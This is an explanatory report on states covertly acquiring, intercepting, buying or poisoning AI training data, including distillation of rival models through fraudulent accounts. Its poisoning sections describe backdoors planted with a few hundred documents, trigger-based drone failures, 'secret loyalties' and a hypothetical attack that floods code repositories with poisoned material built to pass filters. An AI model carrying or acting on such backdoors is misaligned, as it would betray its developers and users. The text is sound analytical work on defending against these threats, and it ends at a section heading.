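# Covert Acquisition and Poisoning of AI Training Data by States

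## What is training data, and why would an intelligence service want it or want to spoil it?

Training data is the material from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns: text, images, computer code, recordings, human ratings and practice tasks. A modern model's behaviour comes from this data rather than from rules programmers write line by line, so a country with better data can build a better model, and an outsider who changes the data can change the model. A state may acquire data covertly to improve its own AI, by theft, by interception or through a purchase that hides the real buyer. It may also slip false or malicious material into a rival's data, which computer scientists call data poisoning. Covert acquisition is a long-standing espionage practice applied to a new target, while poisoning is newer, and most of the firm knowledge about it comes from experiments.

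### From web page to chatbot

The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start as billions of random numbers. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token (a unit of roughly a short word or part of one), and the program adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. Predictions are scored only on whether they match the text, so if many pages repeat a falsehood, the model learns to predict it.

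Most companies keep the details of their training data secret, so the best information about the process comes from the few developers that publish theirs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives a similarly full account of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The leading commercial developers probably follow much the same sequence but spend far more on the last stage.

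Developers usually start with a web crawl, an automated copy of large parts of the web. The best-known public crawl comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit whose November 2026 edition holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. A raw crawl is full of menus, advertisements and spam, so the K2 team sorts pages by language, drops unwanted web addresses, cleans the text line by line, removes personal information and deletes duplicates. Three automatic classifiers then score what remains, and each page keeps its highest score. About 15 per cent of the 6.75 trillion tokens scored landed in the top tier. Such classifiers recognise well-made explanatory prose, but they do not check facts and cannot establish who wrote a page or why.

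The filtered text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage, which gives the model most of its knowledge. The K2 team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. A shorter stage, called mid-training, continues this training on more carefully chosen material. For the same model, the team used 1.9 trillion tokens of long documents, step-by-step reasoning, code and records of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools.

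A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, the last part of the process, shapes its behaviour with much smaller sets of data. Developers show the model example answers to imitate. They also show it pairs of answers and train it towards the better one in each pair. In addition, they give it practice tasks in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment). A checking program scores the outcome, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score. Ettinger and colleagues ran these steps in that order, while the K2 team started with the practice tasks and finished with the example answers.

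The stages of training use vastly different amounts of data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the figures for Olmo 3, at four bytes per token.

| Stage | Typical material | Size for Olmo 3 | Usual origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, code, scientific papers | 5.93 trillion tokens (23.7 terabytes) | Mostly public |
| Mid-training | Selected mathematics, code, long documents | 150 billion tokens (600 gigabytes) | Mixed |
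| Post-training | Example answers, ranked answers, graded tasks | 45 billion tokens (180 gigabytes) | Mostly private at commercial developers |

Olmo 3's data is free to download, so nobody needs to steal it, but it illustrates why a thief might prefer another developer's post-training data to its pretraining data. Olmo 3's post-training set would fit on a memory stick. The pretraining set is some 130 times larger and consists mostly of things that anyone can collect.

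Text can also reach a chatbot's answers without being used in training. Many chatbots run a search when a user asks a question and draw on the results, which engineers call retrieval. A false page fetched this way does not change the model, so deleting the page removes the error, whereas a falsehood learned in training stays in the model after its source is deleted. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, counts corrupted retrieval sources as a form of poisoning. Corrupted retrieval sources and corrupted training data need separate treatment because a reader cannot tell from a wrong answer alone which of them caused it.

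### What is free and what is expensive

Public data is open to everyone, including rivals, and developers rely heavily on collections that others have assembled. Common Crawl lists filtered datasets that Google, Meta and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, among others, have derived from its crawls. About 70 per cent of the pretraining data for *Motif 3* (2026), a model with a particular emphasis on Korean, came from collections that the chip company NVIDIA had published. Developers who use such collections inherit the choices of the people who assembled them and any contamination those people missed.

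Good public text is also running short. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an account of the data trade by the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the high-quality human writing on the open internet as practically used up. Developers increasingly make up the shortfall with synthetic text, which is generated by models. About 10 trillion of the tokens in the K2 team's pretraining data are synthetic, and much of that text came from two freely available models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. It is ordinary practice with open models, but covert distillation of closed commercial models was the subject of a US government advisory in 2026.

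AI developers now pay for data that the web never contained, and expert answers are the clearest example. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys who would teach and grade models. Much of this work goes through Mercor, a San Francisco company that hires professionals for AI developers and has had both OpenAI and Anthropic as customers. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on these workers, follows a writer who joined several hundred others on one project. They wrote questions that a user might ask and an ideal answer to each, then listed in detail what made the answer ideal. A single task took hours. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training.

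Graded practice tasks cost more, because somebody has to build a simulated workplace and a program to grade the results. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such tasks in the following year. Chinese developers buy records of real work, paying 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions in an application and around 10,000 yuan for a complete working process, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026).

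Unlike the other kinds of training data, battlefield and sensor data exist only because an armed force was present to record them. Examples include drone footage from a front line, sonar recordings of a particular class of submarine, and radar returns from a new aircraft. Contractors cannot produce them to order, and the forces that hold them rarely have a motive to sell. They are the most familiar of these targets for intelligence services, which collected such recordings long before anyone trained a model on them.

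Foreign buyers can purchase some private data, though. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. An intelligence service has little reason to steal what its country's companies can buy. It has the most reason to steal data that nobody sells, such as the tasks and marking criteria that a rival developer commissioned for itself, the conversations of that developer's users, or the recordings of a rival country's armed forces. Companies like Mercor are attractive targets because each holds material for several competing developers. Huxiu reports that four terabytes of data have already leaked from Mercor, after which Meta suspended its work with the company.

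### Two ways to harm data

In information security, theft is a breach of confidentiality, which means that sensitive information stays secret. Poisoning is a breach of integrity, which means that data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies both terms to AI. The owner keeps every file in either case and may never notice a theft, but after a poisoning some of the files serve the attacker's purposes. Public data isn't confidential, but its integrity matters as much as that of any secret archive, and strangers can add to it by publishing on the web.

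Theft can also make poisoning easier. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker with inside access can study a developer's filters and design poisoned material to pass them, whereas an outsider who scatters material across the public web cannot know whether any of it will get through. So a theft that looks like an attempt to catch up may be preparation for poisoning.

Data poisoning is the deliberate placing or altering of training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Training data is also full of honest mistakes, which developers tolerate. The K2 team, for example, did not check most of its synthetic mathematics or run its synthetic code, reasoning that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of useful tokens. This is sensible when the errors are unrelated to one another, but a poisoner chooses errors that all push the model toward the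 same behavior.

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by their purpose. Model sabotage makes a model less capable or reliable, while model subversion makes it serve the attacker's interests. The simplest kind of subversion is a steady political slant, which testers can find by asking repeatedly about sensitive subjects. A backdoor is harder to find because it is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that flies and fires normally in every test, then fails to engage a target that carries a certain visual marker. The most extreme kind they describe is "secret loyalties", in which a model would pursue the attacker's goals on its own initiative without any trigger. They judge that current models lack the ability to do this.

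A state's possible aims follow from these distinctions. It may want to advance its own AI, for which it needs to obtain data. It may want to sabotage a rival's AI by degrading it. Or it may want to subvert a rival's AI by steering what it says and, increasingly, what it does, now that models write software and operate machines. These aims call for different targets and different degrees of patience, and evidence that a state pursues one is weak evidence that it pursues another. For instance, a government that steals data for its own models may have no interest in corrupting a rival's.

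The basic defence against any kind of tampering is provenance, a checkable record of where data came from, who handled it and how it was changed. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 model family, gives a small working example. Its developers sealed their pretraining data as 806 files and computed a digital fingerprint from the contents. If anyone later alters a file, the fingerprint will no longer match. The fingerprint cannot show whether the data had been tampered with before it was sealed, so it provides only part of the record that provenance requires.

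### Who acts, and how anyone knows

The cases involve three kinds of actor. An intelligence service acts on a government's orders. A company may take data for commercial reasons while its government tolerates or helps it. An independent actor, such as a criminal gang, an activist group or a curious researcher, does not work for any government. Hershkovitz's longer list includes insiders, but they are better treated as a means of access, because an engineer who copies files may be acting for a foreign service, for a competitor or out of a grudge.

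Technique alone is seldom enough to distinguish these actors. To show that poisoning already happens outside the laboratory, Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a single security researcher who planted text in public code repositories. Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an operation and on whose orders, therefore requires other evidence. Attributing a Chinese company's operation to the Chinese state requires separate evidence of the state's involvement.

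Writing on this subject easily mixes what has happened with what could happen. The summary of Hershkovitz's memorandum calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but twenty pages later the memorandum describes attacks on the training stages of deployed language models as "largely theoretical". Both statements are defensible, since the method works in experiments and confirmed uses are few, but a reader who saw only one would be misled. Sorting claims into four grades helps separate what has happened from what could.

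A claim is documented when public records show it. For example, Hershkovitz recounts that material from the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites, has been added to Wikipedia, and anyone can check this in Wikipedia's public edit histories. Whether that material changed any model is a separate claim and needs its own grade.

A claim is alleged when an interested party asserts it. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two competing firms, Micro1 and Scale AI, attacked Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive denied that the company was helping those customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The accusers may be right, but they would also benefit from Mercor's embarrassment.

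A claim is demonstrated when an experiment shows it. For example, Anthropic researchers planted a backdoor in models of several sizes with just 250 malicious documents. Such an experiment shows that an attack can work under the test conditions, but not that anyone has carried one out in practice.

A claim is conjectured when somebody has only argued that it is possible. Banerjee and Aarne open with a scenario they label hypothetical, set in late 2028, in which Chinese operatives break into an American AI company, learn how its filters work and flood public code repositories with material that will pass them. The company's next coding model then inserts subtle flaws into American software for nine months before anyone notices. Experiments support some parts of the scenario, such as backdoors created by planted documents, but no public record shows a state completing the whole sequence.

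## How have states stolen, intercepted or bought data that can train AI?

Governments have copied foreign data in bulk for decades, and much of it could be used to train AI models. Each case needs separate evidence of who took the data and what they did with it. Investigators have often shown who took it, but proof that anyone trained a model on it is much harder to find. Accounts of how it was used tend to rest on an official's opinion.

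### Breaking in

The largest known thefts are of records about Americans. US officials say hackers working for Beijing copied four huge collections within a few years. Most figures in the table come from NPR's *China's Microsoft Hack May Have Had A Bigger Purpose Than Just Spying* (2021), and the number of fingerprints is from Insurance Journal (2020).

| Victim | Made public | What the hackers copied | People affected |
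|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency | 2015 | Background investigations for security clearances; 5.6 million fingerprints | 21.5 million |
| Anthem, a health insurer | 2015 | Names, birth dates, social security numbers | 78 million |
| Equifax, a credit reporting agency | 2017 | Identity and credit records | 147.9 million |
| Starwood, a hotel group owned by Marriott | 2018 | Reservations, payment cards, passport details | 500 million, as first announced |

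The Equifax theft has the firmest attribution. In February 2020 the US Justice Department announced a nine-count indictment of four named members of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Attorney General William Barr alleged that they got in through a flaw in the website where consumers dispute their credit reports, then spent weeks exploring the network and collecting passwords before copying the records (*Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*). None of the four has stood trial. Responsibility for the OPM theft is more contested. Fortune (2015) reported that Chinese officials accepted that the theft had happened but told their American counterparts that criminals had done it without the state's approval.

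Barr added that such thefts "can feed China's development of artificial intelligence tools" and help its spies choose targets. William Evanina, then head of US counterintelligence, also listed AI among the future uses of the Equifax data, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Aims to Stop Flow of Private Data to China With Charges* (2020). The same outlet reported that US officials said they had no evidence that anyone was using the data. Neither Barr nor Evanina claimed to have seen a model trained on it. A detailed indictment supports the allegation of theft, but the data's use in AI is conjecture.

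The same argument arose a year later about a different kind of theft. In January 2021 the security company Volexity noticed intruders downloading mail from a client's Microsoft Exchange server, which stores an organisation's email and calendars. They had found several coding errors that let them pass off their own requests as the server's. For some weeks they chose their victims carefully. At the end of February, while Microsoft was still preparing a fix, they and other groups operating from China took data from tens of thousands of organisations, including dentists' offices and school districts. *U.S. and global allies blame China for Microsoft Exchange hack attack* (Follain, Leonard and Mehrotra, 2021) reports that the United States, Britain and other allies formally blamed actors affiliated with the Chinese government that July. China denies responsibility.

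NPR spent months interviewing company staff, forensic experts and intelligence officials about the hack, and reported that some officials believed it served China's AI ambitions. They reasoned that China had declared AI a national priority in 2017, that AI needs large and varied data, and that a dentist's email has no obvious value to a spy. Kiersten Todt, a former director of a presidential commission on cybersecurity and a leading proponent of this view, also told NPR, "We don't know what the Chinese are building". The same facts fit a more ordinary explanation, that the hackers expected a fix within days and so broke into as many servers as they could, leaving it until later to find out which ones mattered.

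The Chinese state uses contractors to acquire some of this data. In February 2024, more than 570 internal files leaked from i-Soon, a Shanghai contractor whose customers include the police, the Ministry of State Security and the army. According to The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024), one spreadsheet listed 80 foreign targets that i-Soon appeared to have breached. The entries included 95.2 gigabytes of Indian immigration data, 3 terabytes of call logs from the South Korean telephone company LG U Plus, and a 459-gigabyte sample of road-mapping data from Taiwan. Axios' *Leaked documents detail inner-workings of China's vast hacking operations* (2024) also describes a spreadsheet entry for hundreds of gigabytes of data on Taiwan's road maps and its telecommunications and cloud providers.

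The leak is probably genuine, though it contained lists and summaries rather than the stolen data itself. PBS's *Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike* reports that outside specialists thought it was genuine. It also reports that two i-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating how the files got out, which suggests the files were not forged. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers over the company's hacking.

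Analysts saw a military purpose in the Taiwanese road data, since an invading army needs to know where the bridges and tunnels are. Such data could also help train software that drives vehicles or plans their routes, but no public evidence shows that i-Soon's customers used it that way. Judging by its chat logs, the company often collected data before anyone had planned a use for it. When a state security office in southern China asked what i-Soon had on Hong Kong, an employee suggested emails from Malaysia instead. After the company claimed access to the internal network of the Tibetan government in exile, it looked for a buyer and found one in 37 minutes. An intelligence service that buys from such a company ends up with a lot of data it never specifically wanted. Somebody might train a model on that data years later, and outsiders would have little chance of finding out.

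Hackers have also targeted AI developers directly. In *SweetSpecter* (2024), OpenAI reported that a suspected China-based group had tried to trick its employees into opening malicious attachments. The group posed as a ChatGPT user writing to customer support (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). Meanwhile, accounts that probably belonged to the same group were using OpenAI's models to research software vulnerabilities and write code. OpenAI based the attribution on "a credible source" that it did not name, and said its filters had kept the emails out of staff inboxes. It is unknown whether the group wanted training data, the models themselves, users' conversations or simply a foothold in OpenAI's systems.

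In March 2026 criminals with no known state backing planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many AI companies use, and through it breached Mercor, which supplies expert-made training data. A group calling itself Lapsus$ then claimed to hold 4 terabytes of Mercor's files, including workers' personal details, video interviews with experts, and source code. Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, reports an alleged asking price of $1 million for a non-exclusive copy. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so if the files included finished work from even a few projects, a rival could have bought that work for a small fraction of what it cost to produce.

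The four-terabyte figure comes from the thieves. Huxiu repeated it as fact, but TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* noted that Mercor had not confirmed it. It is also unclear how much of the haul was training data rather than personnel files. Mercor's customers still took the threat seriously. Meta suspended its contracts, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Part of the worry was that tasks and marking guides reveal which abilities a developer is working on and how it measures them, which may be more useful to a competitor than the answers. Investors seem to have been less worried. By July Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

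In October 2026, criminals stole datasets and other AI-related material from another supplier, Fireworks, which provides AI systems to more than 10,000 customers. They reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider, as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. An intelligence service that had no part in such a theft could still buy a copy of the data through an intermediary, and the police inquiry would lead only to the criminals. No public evidence shows that any service has done so.

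### Insiders

An employee can copy files without breaking into anything. In the best-known AI case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, Ding pasted text from internal documents into the notes application on a work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Ding took more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023, while setting up an AI company in China, and had applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government. Under US law, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The verdict therefore establishes a link to the Chinese state, but does not establish that Chinese officials directed the theft.

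The secrets in Ding's case covered Google's AI chips, its network hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, but not datasets. Prosecutors came closer to charging the theft of a dataset itself in the Equifax case. Barr described the company's compiled data and database designs as trade secrets, developed through decades of investment, which the PLA hackers stole along with the personal details. The same reasoning could protect a collection of training data whose individual items are unremarkable, if its owner had kept the collection secret.

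An intelligence service could get training data by having someone sign up as a contractor at a data supplier, without needing an engineer's access. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) puts the workforce of each of the leading American suppliers at tens of thousands of contractors. They work remotely and see tasks, ideal answers and marking criteria as part of the job. North Korea has done something similar in the wider software industry. In January 2025 the FBI warned that North Korean workers, hired remotely under false identities, had copied their employers' code and were demanding money to keep it private. Whether any state has placed people among the contractors who write training data is conjecture.

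### Interception

In one case, journalists have reported that an intelligence agency trained a language model on data it had collected. Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in March 2025, in the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had used phone calls and text messages it had intercepted from Palestinians in the occupied territories. Three former security officials confirmed the project to them. The reporters also drew on a public talk at a 2024 conference in Tel Aviv by Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former military intelligence technologist who claimed a leading role in the project. Sayedoff said the team had tried to gather all the Arabic the state had ever held. The collection came to roughly 100 billion words.

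The unit used intercepts because most published Arabic is in the formal language of news and books, whereas people speak and text in dialects. A model trained on the web therefore performs poorly on the conversations a signals agency monitors, and there is no public archive of private phone calls to train on instead. The unit wanted a model that could answer questions about its targets and search huge volumes of their conversations.

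The collection is small by the standards of general-purpose models. At one or two tokens per word, it comes to around 1 per cent of the pretraining data for the K2 team's largest model. It would be a poor source for teaching a model chemistry or programming, but it may be the best existing collection of one population's everyday speech.

The evidence is journalism based on named and unnamed insiders, which is weaker than an official document but stronger than the evidence for any of the thefts described so far. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had used it. The Israeli military declined to answer their questions about it. The case also differs from a race between AI powers, since Israel was using the communications of people under its occupation to watch them more closely.

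Signals agencies collect far more speech than this one project used. In August 2025 Davies and Abraham reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinian calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe, where the Israeli military held about 11,500 terabytes of data. Microsoft withdrew some of its services the following month. The reporters described an archive for replaying and analysing calls rather than a training set, but an agency could turn part of such an archive into training data. It is not publicly known whether other countries' agencies have done so.

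### Buying data, openly or under cover

Buying data is often the easiest way to get it. Chinese developers can buy from American data companies under their own names, because US limits on bulk data sales cover personal data but not most of what AI developers buy. EconoTimes cautions that the $500 million estimate for this trade covers all kinds of data work and doesn't separate out simulated workplaces. Some simulated workplaces do reach China. Dagher cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which wrote in January 2026 that the American supplier Surge sells training environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. SemiAnalysis said this access played a large part in improving two of the developers' models.

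American politicians have begun to object. Representative Michael McCaul warned suppliers that they must stop working for China if they want US government contracts. China's People's Daily responded in *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026) that the pressure reflected American anxiety, and that China accounted for only about 2 per cent of one supplier's revenue in the second quarter. Mercor, however, is looking for more Chinese business. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, it plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win model developers there as customers. All these sales are between companies, and they count as acquisition by the Chinese state only if it directed the purchases or received the data.

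A foreign buyer might also invest in the supplier. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, warned that foreign stakes in American companies that label and prepare data could give competitors access to valuable datasets and know-how, and argued that the US Commerce Department's export control bureau should therefore monitor the industry. Without hacking or committing an obvious crime, an investor with a board seat could learn a good deal about what each customer had ordered.

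A purchase is covert when the people who supply the data do not know where it ends up. American agencies buy such data. In January 2022, a panel of advisers to the US Director of National Intelligence reported that the agencies were buying large amounts of commercially available information, including location records from mobile phones. The panel recommended that they catalogue what they had. The director's office declassified the report in June 2023. In January 2024, Senator Ron Wyden released letters in which the National Security Agency acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet traffic. Neither disclosure established that any agency had trained a model on the data.

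The gig-work app Premise shows how a military can commission data from people who do not know they are working for it. The San Francisco company pays users around the world small sums for simple jobs, such as photographing a shop or noting prices. Byron Tau reported in the Wall Street Journal in June 2021 that the US military was among its customers and had paid it at least $5 million since 2017. In a pitch to American special forces in Afghanistan, the company offered to have users map mosques, banks and internet cafés, and to monitor mobile and wi-fi signals covertly. Tau reported that the data was used for intelligence and did not report any use in AI, but thousands of photographs taken to order, each with a location and description, are very close to what a developer would commission to train an image recognition system.

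BGI, a Chinese genetics company, collected genetic data through a test that screens a pregnant woman's blood for conditions such as Down's syndrome in the fetus. Kirsty Needham and Clare Baldwin of Reuters found in July 2021 that more than 8 million women worldwide had taken the test, that BGI had developed it with the Chinese military, and that the company used the data to research the traits of populations. China's government-funded gene bank held data on more than 500 of the women, including some from outside China. BGI denied ever giving the authorities data for national security purposes. US government advisers had warned that spring that China could gain economic and military advantages by analysing a large genetic database with AI. The collection and research are well documented, but the advisers were describing a possible future use.

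Taiwan and China have both raised security concerns about mapping data. Global Taiwan Institute's *From Amap to the Foodpanda Acquisition* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese government review rated Amap, a navigation app owned by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, high-risk on nine of fifteen indicators. The review found that the app keeps sending user data to servers in China after the user closes it. In October 2024, China's Ministry of State Security accused an unnamed foreign company of illegally mapping the country under the guise of research into self-driving cars. Developers of self-driving cars need detailed recordings of roads, which would also be useful to military planners. A government could hardly tell the two purposes apart by looking at the data, so AI research is a good cover for espionage and honest researchers are easy to accuse.

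### Does stolen bulk data make better AI?

The claim that stolen personal records improve Chinese AI persisted after the thefts that prompted it. As Dagher recounts, President Biden's February 2024 executive order on sales of Americans' bulk data included a finding that such data can "fuel the creation and refinement of artificial intelligence". Whether it can depends on the kind of AI. US officials first made the claim before ChatGPT existed, when NPR explained AI to its audience as finding patterns and recognising speech or faces. The idea that more data about people makes better AI is more plausible for those systems than for today's leading language models.

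A name, an address, a birth date and a social security number take up perhaps 100 bytes, so such records for 150 million people would come to about 15 gigabytes. At four bytes per token, that is less than 4 billion tokens, or under a tenth of one per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining data. A model would also learn very little from them, since the digits of a social security number contain almost no pattern. The K2 team strips such details out of its training text.

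The mail stolen in the Exchange hack is a better candidate for training data. Business email is natural prose about real work, with attachments, replies and decisions. Very little of it is public, so researchers have relied for two decades on about half a million messages from the energy company Enron, which a US regulator released after the company collapsed. A developer could use the correspondence of tens of thousands of organisations to help train models for office work. It would first have to remove spam, signatures and duplicates, and then make sure that the model never reproduced a recognisable message for a user. No evidence has emerged that anyone tried to train a model on the stolen mail.

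Systems that recognise faces, voices or fingerprints depend much more on data about people, because they learn from many labelled examples of what they have to recognise. But apart from OPM's fingerprints, the four American collections are mainly text and numbers, as NPR and Barr describe them. The South Korean data in the i-Soon files consisted of call logs, which record who rang whom and when, and no speech system can learn to transcribe conversation from those. A country that can film and record more than a billion people at home also has less need to steal face and voice data from abroad, except where its systems handle foreign faces, accents or dialects badly.

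The need for text in regional languages is the strongest case for covert collection, as the Israeli project suggests. That need does less to explain China's thefts, because American credit files would not ease a shortage of good Chinese text. Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, as Stan (2026) reported in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and Beijing has responded with a plan to build national datasets by 2028.

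Bulk personal data is most clearly useful for finding and understanding particular people. Around 2013, Chinese intelligence began to identify undercover CIA officers soon after they landed in African and European countries, sometimes as soon as they cleared passport control. Three former US officials described this in Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*. The Microsoft Exchange hackers needed the exact email addresses of server administrators, which were not public. A leading theory among investigators was that the hackers had mined personal information from earlier hacks or from social media, according to Fox Business' *Suspected China hack of Microsoft shows signs of prior reconnaissance*.

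AI speeds up this kind of work mostly by reading the data rather than by training on it. US agencies suspect China of using AI to sift through its stolen records, Asia Financial reported, but Beijing denies it. Leaked papers from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe a database with about 23 million Taiwanese household registration records and detailed files on 170 politicians, according to Voice for Tibet's *Chinese database for spying on Taiwanese leaked*. Without training a new model, an analyst could use an off-the-shelf one to search such a database for who is in debt, who has relatives in China, or who runs a particular local party office. Someone could also train a small model on clearance files and credit histories to predict which officials might accept a bribe, but that remains conjecture.

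Frontier AI developers instead want realistic training environments built by experts. Dagher describes how Mercor assembled 256 professionals, with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, who each spent five to ten days building one set of simulated companies. A realistic copy of an office messaging system costs around $300,000, and developers pay four or five times the ordinary price for an exclusive environment. That premium suggests which data is most worth stealing. A few gigabytes of unreleased tasks and the programs that grade them would probably improve a leading model more than all the records stolen from Equifax.

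Chinese developers have a particular need for such material. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute who visited most of China's leading AI companies in the spring of 2026, found "almost no data industry" there comparable to America's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has concluded that this weakness pushes them towards training on the answers that American models give any user.

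## Is training on a rival model's answers a form of espionage?

A developer can get training data without a break-in by questioning a rival's model and keeping the answers, which is called distillation. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this covertly on a huge scale. Most of the evidence they have published shows companies copying other companies. The clearest case of copying by a Chinese state body is small, and the researchers who did it described it in a journal.

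### From answers to a training set

The developer decides what its own model should learn, such as how to fix software bugs, and prepares thousands of questions on the subject. It sends them to a stronger model, which engineers call the teacher, and stores each question with its answer. People or programs then discard the wrong and repetitive answers. The developer trains its own model, the student, on the remaining pairs, as it would on example answers from paid experts.

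Training sets built from a rival model's answers can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

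The reasoning behind an answer is often more valuable than the answer itself. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A student model trained on those steps learns a method it can apply to new problems. Developers restrict access to this reasoning, so copiers ask the model to reconstruct the steps behind a finished answer. The teacher model can also write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts, work that developers otherwise buy from companies like Mercor.

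Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and anyone may distil an open model whose licence allows it. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the building of competing models from their models' outputs, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. A Chinese developer that wants Claude's answers in bulk therefore has to hide its identity. It can open accounts with false details, buy access from resellers that pool many customers' requests, or go through intermediaries that remove identifying information.

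A rival model's answers are cheap. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens of output from Claude Sonnet 4, so a billion tokens cost $15,000 at list price. Recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to teach models, and at that rate $15,000 pays for about a week of one lawyer's time.

### What the American companies reported

The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese developers.

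| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, image recognition | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
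| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request data and infrastructure; timing matched its product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. If an average answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the answers would total about 16 billion tokens, roughly a third the size of Olmo 3's post-training data, and DeepSeek's share would be 150 million.

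The traffic averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might produce in a few weeks. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because supposedly unrelated accounts sent near-identical prompts and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and had synchronized activity. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

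Anthropic published its totals and conclusions but not the underlying records. It also used the announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. The attributions are specific enough to be credible, but outsiders can't check them, so they remain allegations.

OpenAI was more cautious at first. In a letter to the House of Representatives' China committee that February, it described evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models (quoted in Defense One, 2026). On 30 September it went further and accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

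Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to draw out its reasoning. The group said it had seen many such attempts by private companies and researchers around the world, but no direct attacks on its models by state-backed hacking groups. In congressional testimony that spring, Mahmood listed Google and xAI among the companies that had accused Chinese developers of distilling their models.

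### Washington's accusations and Beijing's replies

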